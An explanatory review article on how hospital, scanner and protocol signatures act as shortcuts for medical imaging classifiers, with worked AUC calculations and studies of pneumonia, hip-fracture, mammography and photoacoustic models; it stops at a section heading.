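# Hospital and scanner identity in medical imaging AI: a shortcut for classifiers and a label for training and testing them

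## What do site, scanner, shortcut and environment mean?

Medical imaging AI is software that takes a radiograph, a CT or MRI scan, or a digitised tissue slide and returns a judgement, most often the probability that the patient has a certain disease. Most of this software now uses neural networks. Developers train a network on many thousands of images that already have a diagnosis, rather than writing rules for recognising the disease. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers until its answers agree with those diagnoses. The network can therefore rely on anything in the images that helps predict the diagnosis. This includes signs of disease, but also the marks that a hospital and its machines leave on every picture, which help because some hospitals see far more of the disease than others.

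The *acquisition site* is the hospital, department or laboratory that produced an image or a tissue slide. A *scanner* is one machine or, loosely, one model of machine. A large hospital runs several scanners, and many hospitals use the same model. *Acquisition metadata* record how an image was made, including the site, scanner model, software version and protocol settings. A *site signature* is anything in the image itself that reveals the site or scanner that produced it.

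Researchers use these terms more loosely than this. In *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining*, a brain MRI study, Rahbar (2026) uses "site" to cover the scanner, the scan settings and the people each centre recruited. In *Auditing Liver Fibrosis Staging under Scanner Shift*, Pritha, Wang and Hu (2026) use the word to mean a scanner when discussing MRI and a medical centre when discussing tissue.

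### From the patient to the file

A doctor orders a chest radiograph for a patient with a cough. In the workflow that *DICOMweb™* describes, a radiography technician makes the image on an X-ray unit and sends it to an archive, where a radiologist opens it and writes a report.

The technician first positions the patient. Patients who can stand usually face the detector, with the X-ray beam coming from behind, while for those too ill to get up the beam comes from the front. The position affects the image because the proportions of the anatomy depend on distance from the X-ray source. *PadChest* (2019), which introduced a large Spanish collection of chest radiographs, gives the outline of the heart as an example. Hearts will therefore look larger in images from a department that images many patients in bed. The technician also adds a marker for left or right, and hospitals have their own markers.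 *Rethinking Annotation Granularity for Overcoming Shortcuts in Deep Learning-based Radiograph Diagnosis* (2021) reproduces radiographs with these markers plainly visible. In breast imaging, *Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography* (2023) compares a collection that has bright markers with text to one that has dimmer markers without text.

The detector and the exposure settings then affect noise, sharpness and contrast. Radiologists rarely see the raw measurement, because the manufacturer's software reduces noise, sharpens edges and adapts contrast to suit the human eye. These processing choices vary a good deal. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings That May Affect the Output* (Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues, 2026) collected the settings of 498 British breast-imaging machines. It found seven models, each running between two and seven versions of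 its workstation software. Five screening units owned the seven Fujifilm machines in the audit, and each unit had its own processing settings. One Siemens machine had a processing profile named after the centre that used it.

Images also differ in how they were compressed and resized, which often happens when a hospital releases them for research. Rafferty and Rajan (2025) point out in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* that the large public collections were downsampled and contrast-adjusted differently before release, which leaves characteristic patterns of intensity.

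The signature of an image's source runs through the whole image, so covering the visible markers does not hide it. In *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*, Dack and Dai (2025) took 100,000 chest radiographs from each of four public collections, stored them all with the same JPEG compression and at the same size, cropped them to the lungs and put black patches over the two upper corners, where markers usually sit. A network then had to name the collection that each image came from. Guessing would give 25%. The best network scored about 99%, and it did almost as well when it saw only the heart and lungs. Even bare outlines of the organs gave 89%, though this figure is harder to interpret because another network had drawn the outlines from the original pixels and because the four collections differ in their patients as well as their machines.

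A tissue slide starts with a surgeon removing a piece of tumour. The laboratory either freezes the tissue or fixes it in formalin and embeds it in paraffin wax. Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021) explain in *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy* that each method leaves its own artefacts. A technician cuts a thin section and stains it with two dyes, hematoxylin and eosin, whose colour and strength depend on the formula and on how long the tissue sits in each. A slide scanner with its own calibration, resolution and magnification then photographs the section, and the software compresses the file.

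The slides that Howard and colleagues studied came from The Cancer Genome Atlas, an American archive to which many institutions sent tissue. A network identified the institution that submitted a slide with an average score between 0.964 and 0.998, depending on the cancer, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A network given only clinical facts about the patients averaged 0.623. The patients therefore differed between institutions, but not nearly enough to explain how accurately the first network identified the institution from the slides.

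### What the file records

Radiology departments store images in a format called DICOM (Digital Imaging and Communications in Medicine). A DICOM file keeps the pixels together with a header, a block of descriptive fields, so that nobody can separate them by accident, as *Thirty Years of the DICOM Standard* explains. The standard, DICOM (2024), has fields for the equipment's manufacturer, model name, serial number and software versions; the institution's name and address; the department; the date of last calibration; and a "station name" that users give to the machine. For X-ray images, it adds the tube voltage, tube current and exposure time.

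Of these fields, only the manufacturer field must be present, but it may be empty. The serial number belongs to the device that created the image file, such as a plate reader, and may not identify the X-ray generator. Details of image processing are harder to find. Mackenzie and colleagues had to look in different places for different manufacturers, including some private fields. *Medical Image Data and Datasets in the Era of Machine Learning* warns that staff also fill in some fields wrongly or leave them blank.

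A disease classifier normally receives an image's pixels but not its header. The site signature is in the pixels, and researchers use the metadata to label it.

### Symbols and measures

Write *X* for an image, *Y* for the disease (1 if present, 0 if absent) and *S* for the site. A network handles *X* in two stages. A long series of layers turns the pixels into a list of numbers, the *features*, written Φ(*X*), and a final layer *w* weighs those numbers and combines them into a score:

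f(X) = w(Φ(X))

The whole arrangement is a *classifier*. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2021) examined networks in which Φ(*X*) can hold 1,024 numbers, none of which is labelled with what it represents.

*Prevalence* is the share of images in a group that show the disease, so the prevalence at site *s* is P(Y = 1 | S = s). In the liver scans that Pritha and colleagues studied, cirrhosis accounted for 38% of the examinations on one scanner, 61% on another and 52% on a third, so knowing which scanner was used gives some information about whether the patient has cirrhosis.

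The usual measure of a classifier is the *AUC* (also written AUROC), the chance that a random diseased case gets a higher score than a random healthy one, with ties counting half:

AUC = P(f(X₁) > f(X₀)) + ½ P(f(X₁) = f(X₀))

Here X₁ is a diseased image and X₀ a healthy one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Because the AUC measures only ranking, it does not depend on the threshold a clinic sets for calling patients back, or on how much more harm a missed pneumonia does than a false alarm. Rafferty and Rajan criticise the field for relying on it too heavily.

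An *internal test* measures the classifier on new patients from the hospitals that supplied the training data. An *external test* uses patients from other hospitals. A classifier that relies on a shortcut may score higher on the internal test than on the external one.

### Shortcuts and environments

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that works on the training data and on test data of the same kind, but fails on data that differ systematically. In its toy example, a network learns to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network does very well on new pictures with the same layout but no better than guessing when the shapes move, because it learned position and ignored shape. Tests on pictures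 with the old layout could not have exposed this. The paper's medical example is the 2018 pneumonia detector that had learned to recognise hospitals.

In images of patients, a shortcut is a cue that predicts *Y* in the training data but is not the disease itself, and that fails when its link to *Y* changes. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, list acquisition protocols, scanner artefacts and hospital-specific workflows among the sources of shortcuts. At a new hospital, the link can disappear or even reverse, and Müller and Berens use a reversal to explain the problem.

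An *environment* is a group of data collected under shared conditions. In imaging, it might be a hospital, a scanner or a protocol. The term entered this literature largely through *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019), which counts different measuring circumstances, locations and times as environments. The paper criticizes the common practice of pooling data from all sources and shuffling them before training. Suppose cows stand on grass in 80% of the pictures from one country and 90% of those from another. This difference is a hint that grass is not part of what makes a cow. Keeping the environments separate preserves that hint, which shuffling would remove.

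### One label, two roles

Hospital identity can be both a shortcut for classifiers and a useful label for training and testing them, as an invented example shows. *Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Segmentation* (2024) notes that a specialised cancer hospital may have more diseased subjects in its data than a community hospital. Suppose each hospital contributes 1,000 radiographs, with tumours on 400 from the cancer hospital and 100 from the community hospital. A classifier that cannot detect tumours and only recognises the cancer hospital's scanner gives every image from that hospital a score of 0.4 and every other image 0.1.

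If one diseased and one healthy image are drawn at random from the pool, the diseased one comes from the cancer hospital with probability 0.8 and the healthy one from the community hospital with probability 0.6. The diseased image therefore scores higher in 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 of draws. In another 0.44, both images come from the same hospital and tie. Ties count half, so the AUC is 0.48 + 0.22 = 0.70. Someone without the site labels would take this for a mediocre but real tumour detector. Computing the AUC separately within each hospital, which requires those labels, gives exactly 0.5 both times.

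A trainer can use the same labels to counter the shortcut, for instance by drawing the training images so that a quarter of those from each hospital show a tumour. Recognising the machine then no longer helps to predict the disease. A tester can use the labels to hold back all the images from a further hospital and measure how much of the 0.70 remains. The classifier does not need to receive the label as an input in either case.

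### Readable, used, harmful

Much confusion in this field comes from treating three claims as one: that the site is *readable* from the image or its features, that the classifier *uses* it, and that this use is *harmful* at a new hospital.

Readability is the easiest to establish. Researchers freeze the network and train a *probe*, a simple second classifier, to predict *S* from Φ(*X*). But high probe accuracy may reflect only information that was already in the scan. Rahbar shrank brain scans from six sites to 12 × 12 × 12 blocks and, without a neural network, predicted the site with a score of 0.95, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The same blocks gave 0.33 for the patient's sex. Features from an untrained network with random weights scored 0.956 for site, against 0.948 for a network trained on about 41,000 brain scans.

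Whether the classifier uses the site depends on the final layer. Suppose that *w* is a plain weighted sum and that moving a patient from one site to another, with the disease unchanged, shifts the features by some vector δ. A probe can read the site if δ is large enough to detect. The classifier's score shifts by w·δ, which can be zero even when δ is large, if *w* is perpendicular to δ. Glocker and colleagues illustrate this with coloured shapes, where the features that separate the colours can also separate the shapes perfectly under different weights, although shape is irrelevant to the colour task. They conclude that a successful probe is necessary but not sufficient for showing use, and compare it to a diagnostic test with perfect sensitivity and unknown specificity. They were concerned with race and sex in chest radiographs, but the argument does not depend on which attribute the probe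 predicts.

Whether using the site does harm depends on where the classifier is used. If the hospitals and their prevalences stay as they were in training, using the site may even make the classifier more accurate. But suppose a new hospital has the cancer hospital's scanner model in its outpatient clinic, with 100 tumours in 1,000 images, and the community hospital's scanner model on its cancer ward, with 400 in 1,000. The invented classifier's AUC would fall from 0.70 to 0.30, which is worse than guessing.

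Real data support the distinction between whether an attribute can be read from a network's features and whether it causes harm. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing*, trained networks to detect fluid around the lungs, some on data in which age and disease were strongly linked and others on age-balanced data. They compared networks whose features revealed age equally well, to within about nine years. Performance differed by an average of 47% per decade of life in the networks trained on linked data and by 1.6% in those trained on balanced data. This is evidence by analogy, because the attribute is age rather than scanner and the harm is unequal accuracy between age groups. Pritha and colleagues studied scanners directly. Every set of features they tested revealed the scanner, with AUCs from 0.857 to 0.998, but across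 13 of these sets, the strength of that signal did not predict how well a model ranked patients on a scanner it had not trained on. They had only three scanners, so the result could easily differ elsewhere.

A classifier can also do badly on unfamiliar images without having taken a shortcut. Mackenzie and colleagues cite a breast-screening AI that began to recall about four times as many cases after an upgrade to the image-processing software that hardly changed how the images looked. A shortcut isn't needed to explain the increase. The upgrade shifted the AI's scores while the recall threshold stayed the same, and the recall rate returned to normal once the threshold was adjusted.

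## How do different disease rates at two hospitals create a shortcut?

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues tested whether a network that detects pneumonia at one hospital can also detect it at another (*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, 2018). As far as they knew, nobody had yet run such a test on a neural network for radiology. Geirhos and colleagues cite their detector as a medical example of a shortcut.

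The team collected 158,323 chest radiographs from three American hospital systems: 112,120 from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 3,807 from Indiana University's network. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, compared with 1.2% of those from NIH and 1.0% of those from Indiana.

They trained one network on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both, and held out a fifth of the patients at each of these two hospitals for testing. They used the Indiana images only for external testing. The AUCs were as follows.

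| Trained on | NIH test | Mount Sinai test | Both tests pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on the pooled test, but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai part and 0.733 on the NIH part. Within each hospital, it scored about the same as a network trained only on that hospital's data, with a difference of no more than about 0.02.

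A pooled AUC can exceed the AUC at either hospital because it also compares patients across hospitals. In this test, about 73% of the possible pairs of a diseased and a healthy image paired a Mount Sinai patient with pneumonia with an NIH patient without it. The published AUCs and image counts imply that the network ranked about 98% or more of those pairs correctly, compared with about 80% when both patients came from Mount Sinai.

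The difference would matter in a clinic. Zech and colleagues set the threshold for flagging an image separately for each test, so that the network caught 95% of pneumonias. The network wrongly flagged 29% of the images without pneumonia on the pooled test, compared with 55% at Mount Sinai and 77% at NIH and Indiana.

A network trained to identify the hospital was right for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images, over 99.9% in both cases, and for 95.6% of the Indiana images. The metal markers that technicians place beside the patient helped a great deal but were not necessary. When the team divided each NIH image into 49 regions, the network could identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty from any one of about 36 of them, on average.

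Another network identified whether Mount Sinai's portable radiographs came from the wards or the emergency department, with no errors in 6,254 test images. The researchers found out why only when they looked through the images afterwards. The wards used Konica Minolta machines and the emergency department used Fujifilm. The archive stored the Fujifilm images with an inverted greyscale, so air looked white, and these images also carried distinctive text. Pneumonia rates differed too, at 41.1% on the wards and 32.8% in the emergency department.

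### What the hospital alone is worth

After outside review, the team added a model that ignored the image and gave every patient the average pneumonia rate of their hospital. Its AUC on the pooled test was 0.861 (95% interval 0.855 to 0.866), higher than any of the networks achieved within a single hospital.

The same counting of pairs as for the invented cancer hospital explains this figure. Let *a* be the share of diseased images that come from the high-prevalence hospital, and *b* the share of healthy images that come from there. The trivial model ranks a random pair correctly with probability a(1 − b), and the pair ties with probability ab + (1 − a)(1 − b). Therefore

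AUC = a(1 − b) + ½[ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)] = ½ + (a − b)/2

The pooled test set had 8,388 images from Mount Sinai and 22,062 from NIH. At each hospital's overall prevalence, about 2,869 of the Mount Sinai images and 266 of the NIH images would show disease, so Mount Sinai's share of the diseased images is a = 2,869/3,135 = 0.915. About 5,519 Mount Sinai images and 21,796 NIH images would be healthy, so its share of the healthy images is b = 5,519/27,315 = 0.202. These shares give an AUC of 0.857. The published accuracy figures imply that pneumonia was slightly more common in Mount Sinai's test images than in its images overall, at about 35.8%, and using that rate gives an AUC of 0.860.

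The same formula shows that even perfect recognition of the department is little help in predicting pneumonia. Most of the portable images came from the wards, and the two pneumonia rates were not very far apart, so *a* is 0.942 and *b* is 0.919. The department alone therefore gives an AUC of only 0.51.

Breast screening is a second case, as large as the first. In *Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography*, cancer appeared in 0.9% of the American screening exams and 31.4% of the British ones. A network scored 0.838 on the American exams, 0.892 on the British exams and 0.945 on the two combined. Based on the paper's test counts, predicting cancer from the country alone would score 0.876 on the combined exams. When the team drew cancers and non-cancers equally from both countries during training, the American score rose to 0.861 and the British score to 0.918, while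 the combined score fell to 0.920.

Polak, Dudek and Hemmerling (2026), in *A corpus-only AUC diagnostic for pooled speech-based depression detection*, extend the calculation to any number of sources. If source *k* has D_k diseased and H_k healthy cases and prevalence p_k, and D and H are the totals, then

AUC = [Σ D_j H_k (over pairs with p_j > p_k) + ½ Σ D_j H_k (over pairs with p_j = p_k)] / (D × H)

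where the second sum includes pairs from the same source. They warn against treating the result as an upper limit for a network or subtracting it from the network's own AUC. The difference between 0.931 and 0.861 is therefore no measure of how much the pneumonia network had learned about lungs. The figure is a warning that a pooled test could reward recognition of the site, and *When Participant Disjoint Validation Is Not Enough to Establish Generalization* (2026), a study of walking patterns in Parkinson's disease, recommends computing a site-only baseline in every multisite study.

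### Changing only the disease rates

Learning the two hospitals' rates cannot fully explain the pooled test results. The network trained only at Mount Sinai, with no NIH images in its training, scored 0.862 on the pooled test, above its score at either hospital. Mount Sinai's patients were older, averaging 63 years against 47 at NIH, and most were too ill to leave the ward for their radiograph. Any pneumonia detector may therefore have rated their images as more abnormal.

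To isolate the effect of the rates, Zech and colleagues built five artificial cohorts, each with 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai, 10,000 from NIH, and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. They varied only how the pneumonia cases were split between the hospitals. In the most extreme cohort, Mount Sinai contributed 990 of the 1,000 patients with pneumonia and 9,010 of the 19,000 without it. That gives a = 0.99, b = 0.474, and a site-only AUC of 0.758. The other site-only values below come from the same formula.

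| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai / NIH | Hospital alone | Network, internal test | Network, Indiana (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.758 | 0.899 | 0.641 (0.552–0.730) |
| 9% / 1% | 0.711 | 0.860 | 0.650 (0.548–0.752) |
| 5% / 5% | 0.500 | 0.739 | 0.732 (0.645–0.819) |
| 1% / 9% | 0.711 | 0.807 | 0.703 (0.616–0.790) |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.758 | 0.849 | 0.683 (0.591–0.775) |

When the two hospitals had equal pneumonia rates, the internal and external results were nearly the same. As the rates moved further apart, the network did better on the internal test and worse at Indiana, regardless of which hospital had more pneumonia.

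The Indiana results need caution because only 39 images there showed pneumonia, so the intervals are wide and overlap throughout the table. The paper's significance tests compare each network's internal result with its own result at Indiana. These are strong evidence that unequal rates inflated the internal score. The evidence that unequal rates also made the networks worse at Indiana is weaker, though the pattern is consistent. With the natural data, the network trained on both hospitals did better at Indiana (0.815) than either single-hospital network (0.725 and 0.756), again with overlapping intervals. Pooling may well have helped at the new hospital, even though the pooled test greatly exaggerated how good the network was.

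Polak and colleagues ran a similar experiment on speech recordings from five collections, whose depression rates ranged from 11% to 52%. With one set of speech features, scores were 0.206 higher in a pooled test than in a test on a left-out collection. The gap fell to 0.023 when they removed people until every collection had the same rate, but was 0.209 when they removed about as many people without changing the rates. In imaging, *SpurBreast* (2025) tied the label of breast MRI scans to the strength of the scanner's magnet. Networks were nearly perfect in training and validation, but their accuracy on test scans dropped to around 50%.

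### The hospital as a prior

A doctor on a ward where a third of the patients have pneumonia should take a faint shadow more seriously than a doctor in a clinic where one patient in a hundred has it. Bayes' rule gives the size of the difference. Write π_s for the prevalence at site *s*, and L(X) for how many times likelier the image is if the patient has pneumonia than if not. If L(X) is the same at both hospitals, then

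odds of pneumonia, given X and s = L(X) × π_s / (1 − π_s)

The last factor, the prior odds, is 0.52 at Mount Sinai and 0.012 at NIH. For a shadow with L(X) = 5, the correct odds of disease are therefore 2.6 at Mount Sinai (a probability of 72%) and 0.06 at NIH (about 6%).

Ranking patients by these probabilities gives the highest AUC achievable on the pool from the same information. A network that can recognise the hospital from the pixels will move towards these probabilities in ordinary training. Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, describe shortcut learning as training that matches a network's scores to the disease rate in each group of images, because doing so improves the fit to the training data. As long as the hospitals and their disease rates stay the same, using the site is statistically sound, and a network that ignored it would give less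 accurate probabilities.

The trouble starts at a new hospital. Suppose its machine makes images like Mount Sinai's, but only 1% of its patients have pneumonia. The network still applies prior odds of 0.52 and reports 72% for the same shadow, when the right answer is about 5%. Someone who knows both prevalences can repair the score:

new odds = old odds × [π_new / (1 − π_new)] / [π_old / (1 − π_old)]

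This is Kina and Petersen's formula, written in odds. It requires knowing which prior the network applied to the image, and that is uncertain when the new hospital resembles neither of the old ones.

A wrong prior does not necessarily lower the AUC. If the network applies the same prior to every patient at the new hospital, the probabilities are wrong but the ranking of patients doesn't change. The ranking gets worse when the prior varies between patients for reasons unrelated to disease, for example because one of the hospital's two machines resembles Mount Sinai's and the other NIH's.

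Kina and Petersen tested the repair on a different shortcut, the chest drains that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. Their network had an AUC of 0.995 on images where drain and disease were both present or both absent, and 0.226 on images where only one was present. Adjusting the scores separately for patients with and without drains, so that both groups had the same assumed prevalence, brought both AUCs to about 0.73. The network's features evidently still held information about the lung, but the learned prior had outweighed it. The test set had only 100 images, and the method requires knowing which group each new patient belongs to.

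### Where the different rates come from

Mount Sinai's 34.2% pneumonia rate surely reflects its patients in part. Most of its radiographs were portable images of inpatients, while all of Indiana's patients were outpatients. But the images were also labelled differently. The software Zech and colleagues used to read Mount Sinai's reports counted an image as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. A different, stricter program had labelled the NIH images, and curators had labelled Indiana's by hand. We can't tell from the study how much of the gap in rates between hospitals comes from each cause.

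Whether Bayes' rule can help depends on why the disease rates differ. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, distinguish several kinds of mismatch between datasets. In a *prevalence shift*, the disease is more common in one place but looks the same in both, and anyone who knows the new rate can correct for it. In an *annotation shift*, people would label the same image differently in the two places. No formula can correct for that without assumptions about how the labelling differs, and someone may have to relabel images. If a network learns the habits of a labeller who readily marks disease as present, it will predict that person's labels, and an internal test that uses the same labels will score those predictions as correct.

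Referral can fall under either heading or neither. Castro and colleagues treat hospital admission as selection by disease, which acts like a prevalence shift. But patients on a ward may also have more advanced pneumonia than outpatients. The disease then looks different, and L(X) is no longer the same at both hospitals. Sometimes whoever assembled the data chose the rate. The British mammograms came from a collection enriched with cancers, so their 31.4% cancer rate is a poor guide to how many women at a British screening clinic have the disease.

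Published disease rates for a single collection can differ widely. *Benchmarking Classification Tasks of Chest X-ray AI* (2025) lists pneumonia in 30% of the images it evaluated from MIMIC-CXR, a large public American collection. Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *When More is Less*, give 6.82% for the same collection. If someone pooled these two selections with other data, a gap that large could create a shortcut by itself.

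Some cues work at more than one hospital. A plain-language account of the pneumonia work, *What are radiological deep learning models actually learning?*, shows maps of the image regions that raised or lowered a network's score. For one NIH patient, the network gave a 5% chance of pneumonia, high enough to rank in the top few per cent. The most suspicious parts of the right lung had lowered the score, and the lower edges of the picture had raised it most. In other images the word "PORTABLE" raised the score. Doctors everywhere order portable radiographs for patients who are too ill to get up, so this cue may well still work when the network is tested on images from another hospital. It is of little use to the doctor, who already knew how ill the patient was and ordered the radiograph to see the lungs.

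### When a second hospital makes the classifier worse

Zech and colleagues pooled data from one pair of hospitals. Compton and colleagues tested the effect of adding a second hospital in 108 settings, using four public collections of chest radiographs and nine labels. In each setting, they trained one network on a single collection and another on that collection plus a second, then tested both on new patients from both hospitals. They divided the test images into four groups, diseased and healthy at each hospital, and recorded the accuracy in the worst group. Adding the second hospital lowered this accuracy in 47 of the 108 settings (43%), even though two of the four groups came from that hospital. When they held the number of training images constant, the share rose to 51%.

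To test whether hospital identity was the cause, the researchers checked which patients were classified less accurately. If hospital A has more disease than hospital B, the rule "A means disease" is right about A's diseased patients and B's healthy ones, and wrong about everyone else. Relying on that rule should raise accuracy for the patients it gets right and lower it for the rest, whereas better recognition of disease should not lower accuracy for anyone. Of the 47 settings that got worse, 37 showed this pattern. A network could also identify which of the four collections an image came from 73% of the time, using only a patch of 8 × 8 pixels from its centre.

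Adding a hospital with little disease also makes a network less likely to report disease at any hospital. Because accuracy, unlike AUC, depends on a threshold, this alone could lower accuracy among diseased patients, even without the shortcut. This explanation fits the finding that, for most diseases, the harm was greater when the added collection had a lower prevalence. It also fits the very low accuracies, such as the median of 0.16 for the worst group in pneumonia. It explains the pattern in the 37 settings less well, so the shortcut probably accounts for a good part of the harm.

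The obvious remedy is to discard healthy images from the hospital with less disease until the rates match. This balancing did better than plain pooling in 45 of the 47 settings where pooling had hurt, but it beat training on the single hospital in only 33 of those. It made results worse in 26 of the 61 settings where pooling had helped, probably because it discards data. Adding a second hospital's images almost always improved the detection of enlarged hearts but often harmed that of pneumonia, which is harder to see. Compton and colleagues suspect that a network is more likely to rely on hospital identity when the disease is hard to recognise.

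In *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI*, Hajishafiezahramini, Hamilton and colleagues (2026) started with 5,997 screening exams from Newfoundland and Labrador, of which 149 were suspicious. They then added cases from an American and a Chinese collection, all of them abnormal. On Newfoundland patients, the AUC fell from 0.737 to 0.640 with the American cases, 0.644 with the Chinese cases and 0.620 with both. A classifier using the same frozen features could identify which collection an image came from almost perfectly.

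The authors conclude that the added cases drew the network towards recognising the source of an image, but one of their own results fits this poorly. They tested the networks on sets that mixed foreign abnormal cases with normal cases from Newfoundland. Recognising the source should have produced a very high AUC on these sets, but the scores stayed near 0.65. A simpler explanation may be that the local suspicious cases had little influence on training because the foreign cases outnumbered them by more than ten to one. The American images were digitised film, and both collections consisted largely of clear lesions, unlike the subtle findings that a screening programme has to catch.

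## Which other classifiers have relied on the scanner, department or protocol?

Members of the pneumonia team later looked for shortcuts within a single hospital system. For *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) collected 23,602 hip radiographs from Mount Sinai, taken on 12 scanners from four manufacturers. Only 3% showed a fracture. For each image they gathered five patient traits (age, sex, body mass index, pain and a recent fall) and 14 "hospital process" variables describing how the hospital had handled the case, including the scanner, the department, the technician and whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority.

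Classifiers predicted each of these 19 variables from the pixels better than chance. The AUC was 1.00 for the scanner model, 0.98 for its manufacturer and 0.79 for an order marked as priority, compared with 0.78 for the fracture itself.

### Matching the healthy patients to the injured ones

A perfect score for identifying the scanner doesn't show that the fracture classifier used that information, so Badgeley and colleagues tested the same classifier on different sets of images. They kept all 207 test images with a fracture and picked about as many without one, either at random or by matching each fracture image to the healthy image with the closest recorded variables.

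| Healthy images matched to fractures on | AUC for fracture |
|---|---|
| Nothing (random choice) | 0.77 |
| Age and sex | 0.76 |
| All five patient traits | 0.67 |
| Patient traits and hospital processes | 0.52 (95% interval 0.46–0.58) |

Matching tests whether the classifier uses the scanner, because it gives each scanner the same share of the fractures as of the healthy images. In the formula for the AUC from recognising the hospital alone, ½ + (a − b)/2, *a* and *b* are then equal, so recognising the scanner gives an AUC of 0.5, however easily the network can do it. The same is true of every other matched variable. A classifier that detects the fractures themselves should keep most of its score, but this one lost nearly all of it. The random selection in the first row rules out the smaller test set as the cause.

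Part of the drop in performance may occur because matching also makes the task harder. The patients without fractures whom it selects tend to be old and thin, and more of them have recently fallen, so their hips may look worse than average. But this is unlikely to explain a drop all the way to chance.

The result doesn't isolate the scanner's effect either. Matching on pain and falls also happened to equalise the fracture rates on the two busiest machines, probably because the hospital sent different patients to different machines. The drop from 0.76 to 0.67 may therefore be partly due to the scanner, and the further drop to 0.52 involves several process variables at once.

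The classifier's design gave it little chance of finding fractures. Badgeley and colleagues shrank each radiograph to 299 × 299 pixels, passed it through a network trained on everyday photographs and reduced the output to ten numbers. The scanner model was the best predictor of eight of those ten. Some images labelled as showing a fracture may also not have shown one, because software had inferred the diagnoses from doctors' notes.

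The same paper includes a counterexample, a hip-fracture detector that William Gale and colleagues had built in Adelaide. Badgeley's team applied the same procedure to its results, and the AUC was 0.99 whether the healthy patients were randomly chosen or fully matched. Fewer variables were available for matching in Adelaide, so the test was less strict, but a score that high makes a large hidden shortcut unlikely. The Adelaide team had about twice as many training images, a fracture rate of 12%, partly hand-checked labels and patients from emergency departments only. They also trained a first network to find the hip joint and crop the image to it, which removed the edges of the picture and kept the joint at 1,024 × 1,024 pixels. Because these all differed at once, the comparison can't show which mattered.

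A shortcut of this kind can do harm even when the classifier stays at the same hospital. If its score already reflects that the patient is 80 and has fallen, a doctor who also knows these facts may count them twice. Badgeley and colleagues simulated such a doctor with a formula that treats the image score and the patient's traits as independent evidence. Its AUC was 0.84, against 0.86 for a model trained on both together, a small but statistically significant difference.

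Training data can also be matched. *Machine Learning with Multi-Site Imaging Data* (2019) pooled brain scans from two British collections and found that accuracy was realistic, close to that at a single site, when the collections matched in age and sex, but too high when their proportions of men and women differed.

### Varying the link between device and disease

Matching works with whatever links between machine and disease already exist in a hospital's data, but an experimenter can also set the link and observe the effect. Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026) did this in *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*. In photoacoustic imaging, laser pulses make tissue emit ultrasound that reveals, for instance, how much oxygen the blood carries. They had images of the calves of 295 people, about half of whom had peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries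 in the legs. The images came from two machines of the same model.

One of the two machines had four broken sensors out of 256 and a ring-shaped noise pattern, while on the other every eighth sensor responded slightly too early. Even after the team used software to correct these faults and line up the depth of the skin, a network identified the machine with an AUC of 1.0. When the network was given only a patch of 3 × 3 millimetres, its AUC was 0.98 with all six wavelengths of light and 0.74 with one.

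The team trained the disease classifiers on sets of 96 images, always with half from each machine and half from people with the disease. They varied only how the images showing disease were divided between the machines. Bender and colleagues give the resulting AUCs in the paper's supplement. In the table below, "75 / 25" means that 75% of the images from one machine and 25% of those from the other showed disease.

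| Disease rates in training | Test: 100 / 0 | Test: 75 / 25 | Test: 50 / 50 | Test: 25 / 75 | Test: 0 / 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 / 50 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| 62.5 / 37.5 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| 75 / 25 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.34 |
| 87.5 / 12.5 | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.09 |
| 100 / 0 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.00 |

The bottom row exactly matches the formula's result for a classifier that recognises only the machine. Networks trained on less extreme data fall in between. Even with rates of 62.5% and 37.5%, a gap that could easily arise between two clinics, the AUC fell from 0.87 to 0.59. The intervals are wide (0.39 to 0.79 for the AUC of 0.59), but the trend is in the same direction in every row with a link.

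Bender and colleagues think the classifier learned the shortcut so readily because the machine was much easier to recognise than the disease, for which the AUC was only about 0.77 when machine and disease were not linked. Compton and colleagues similarly suspect that hospital identity matters most when a disease is hard to see. The two machines had different hardware versions, so images from two identical machines might differ less. The team created the link by selecting images, so the experiment shows how such a classifier would behave but doesn't show that any existing photoacoustic classifier has this fault.

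### A processing error that passed for cirrhosis

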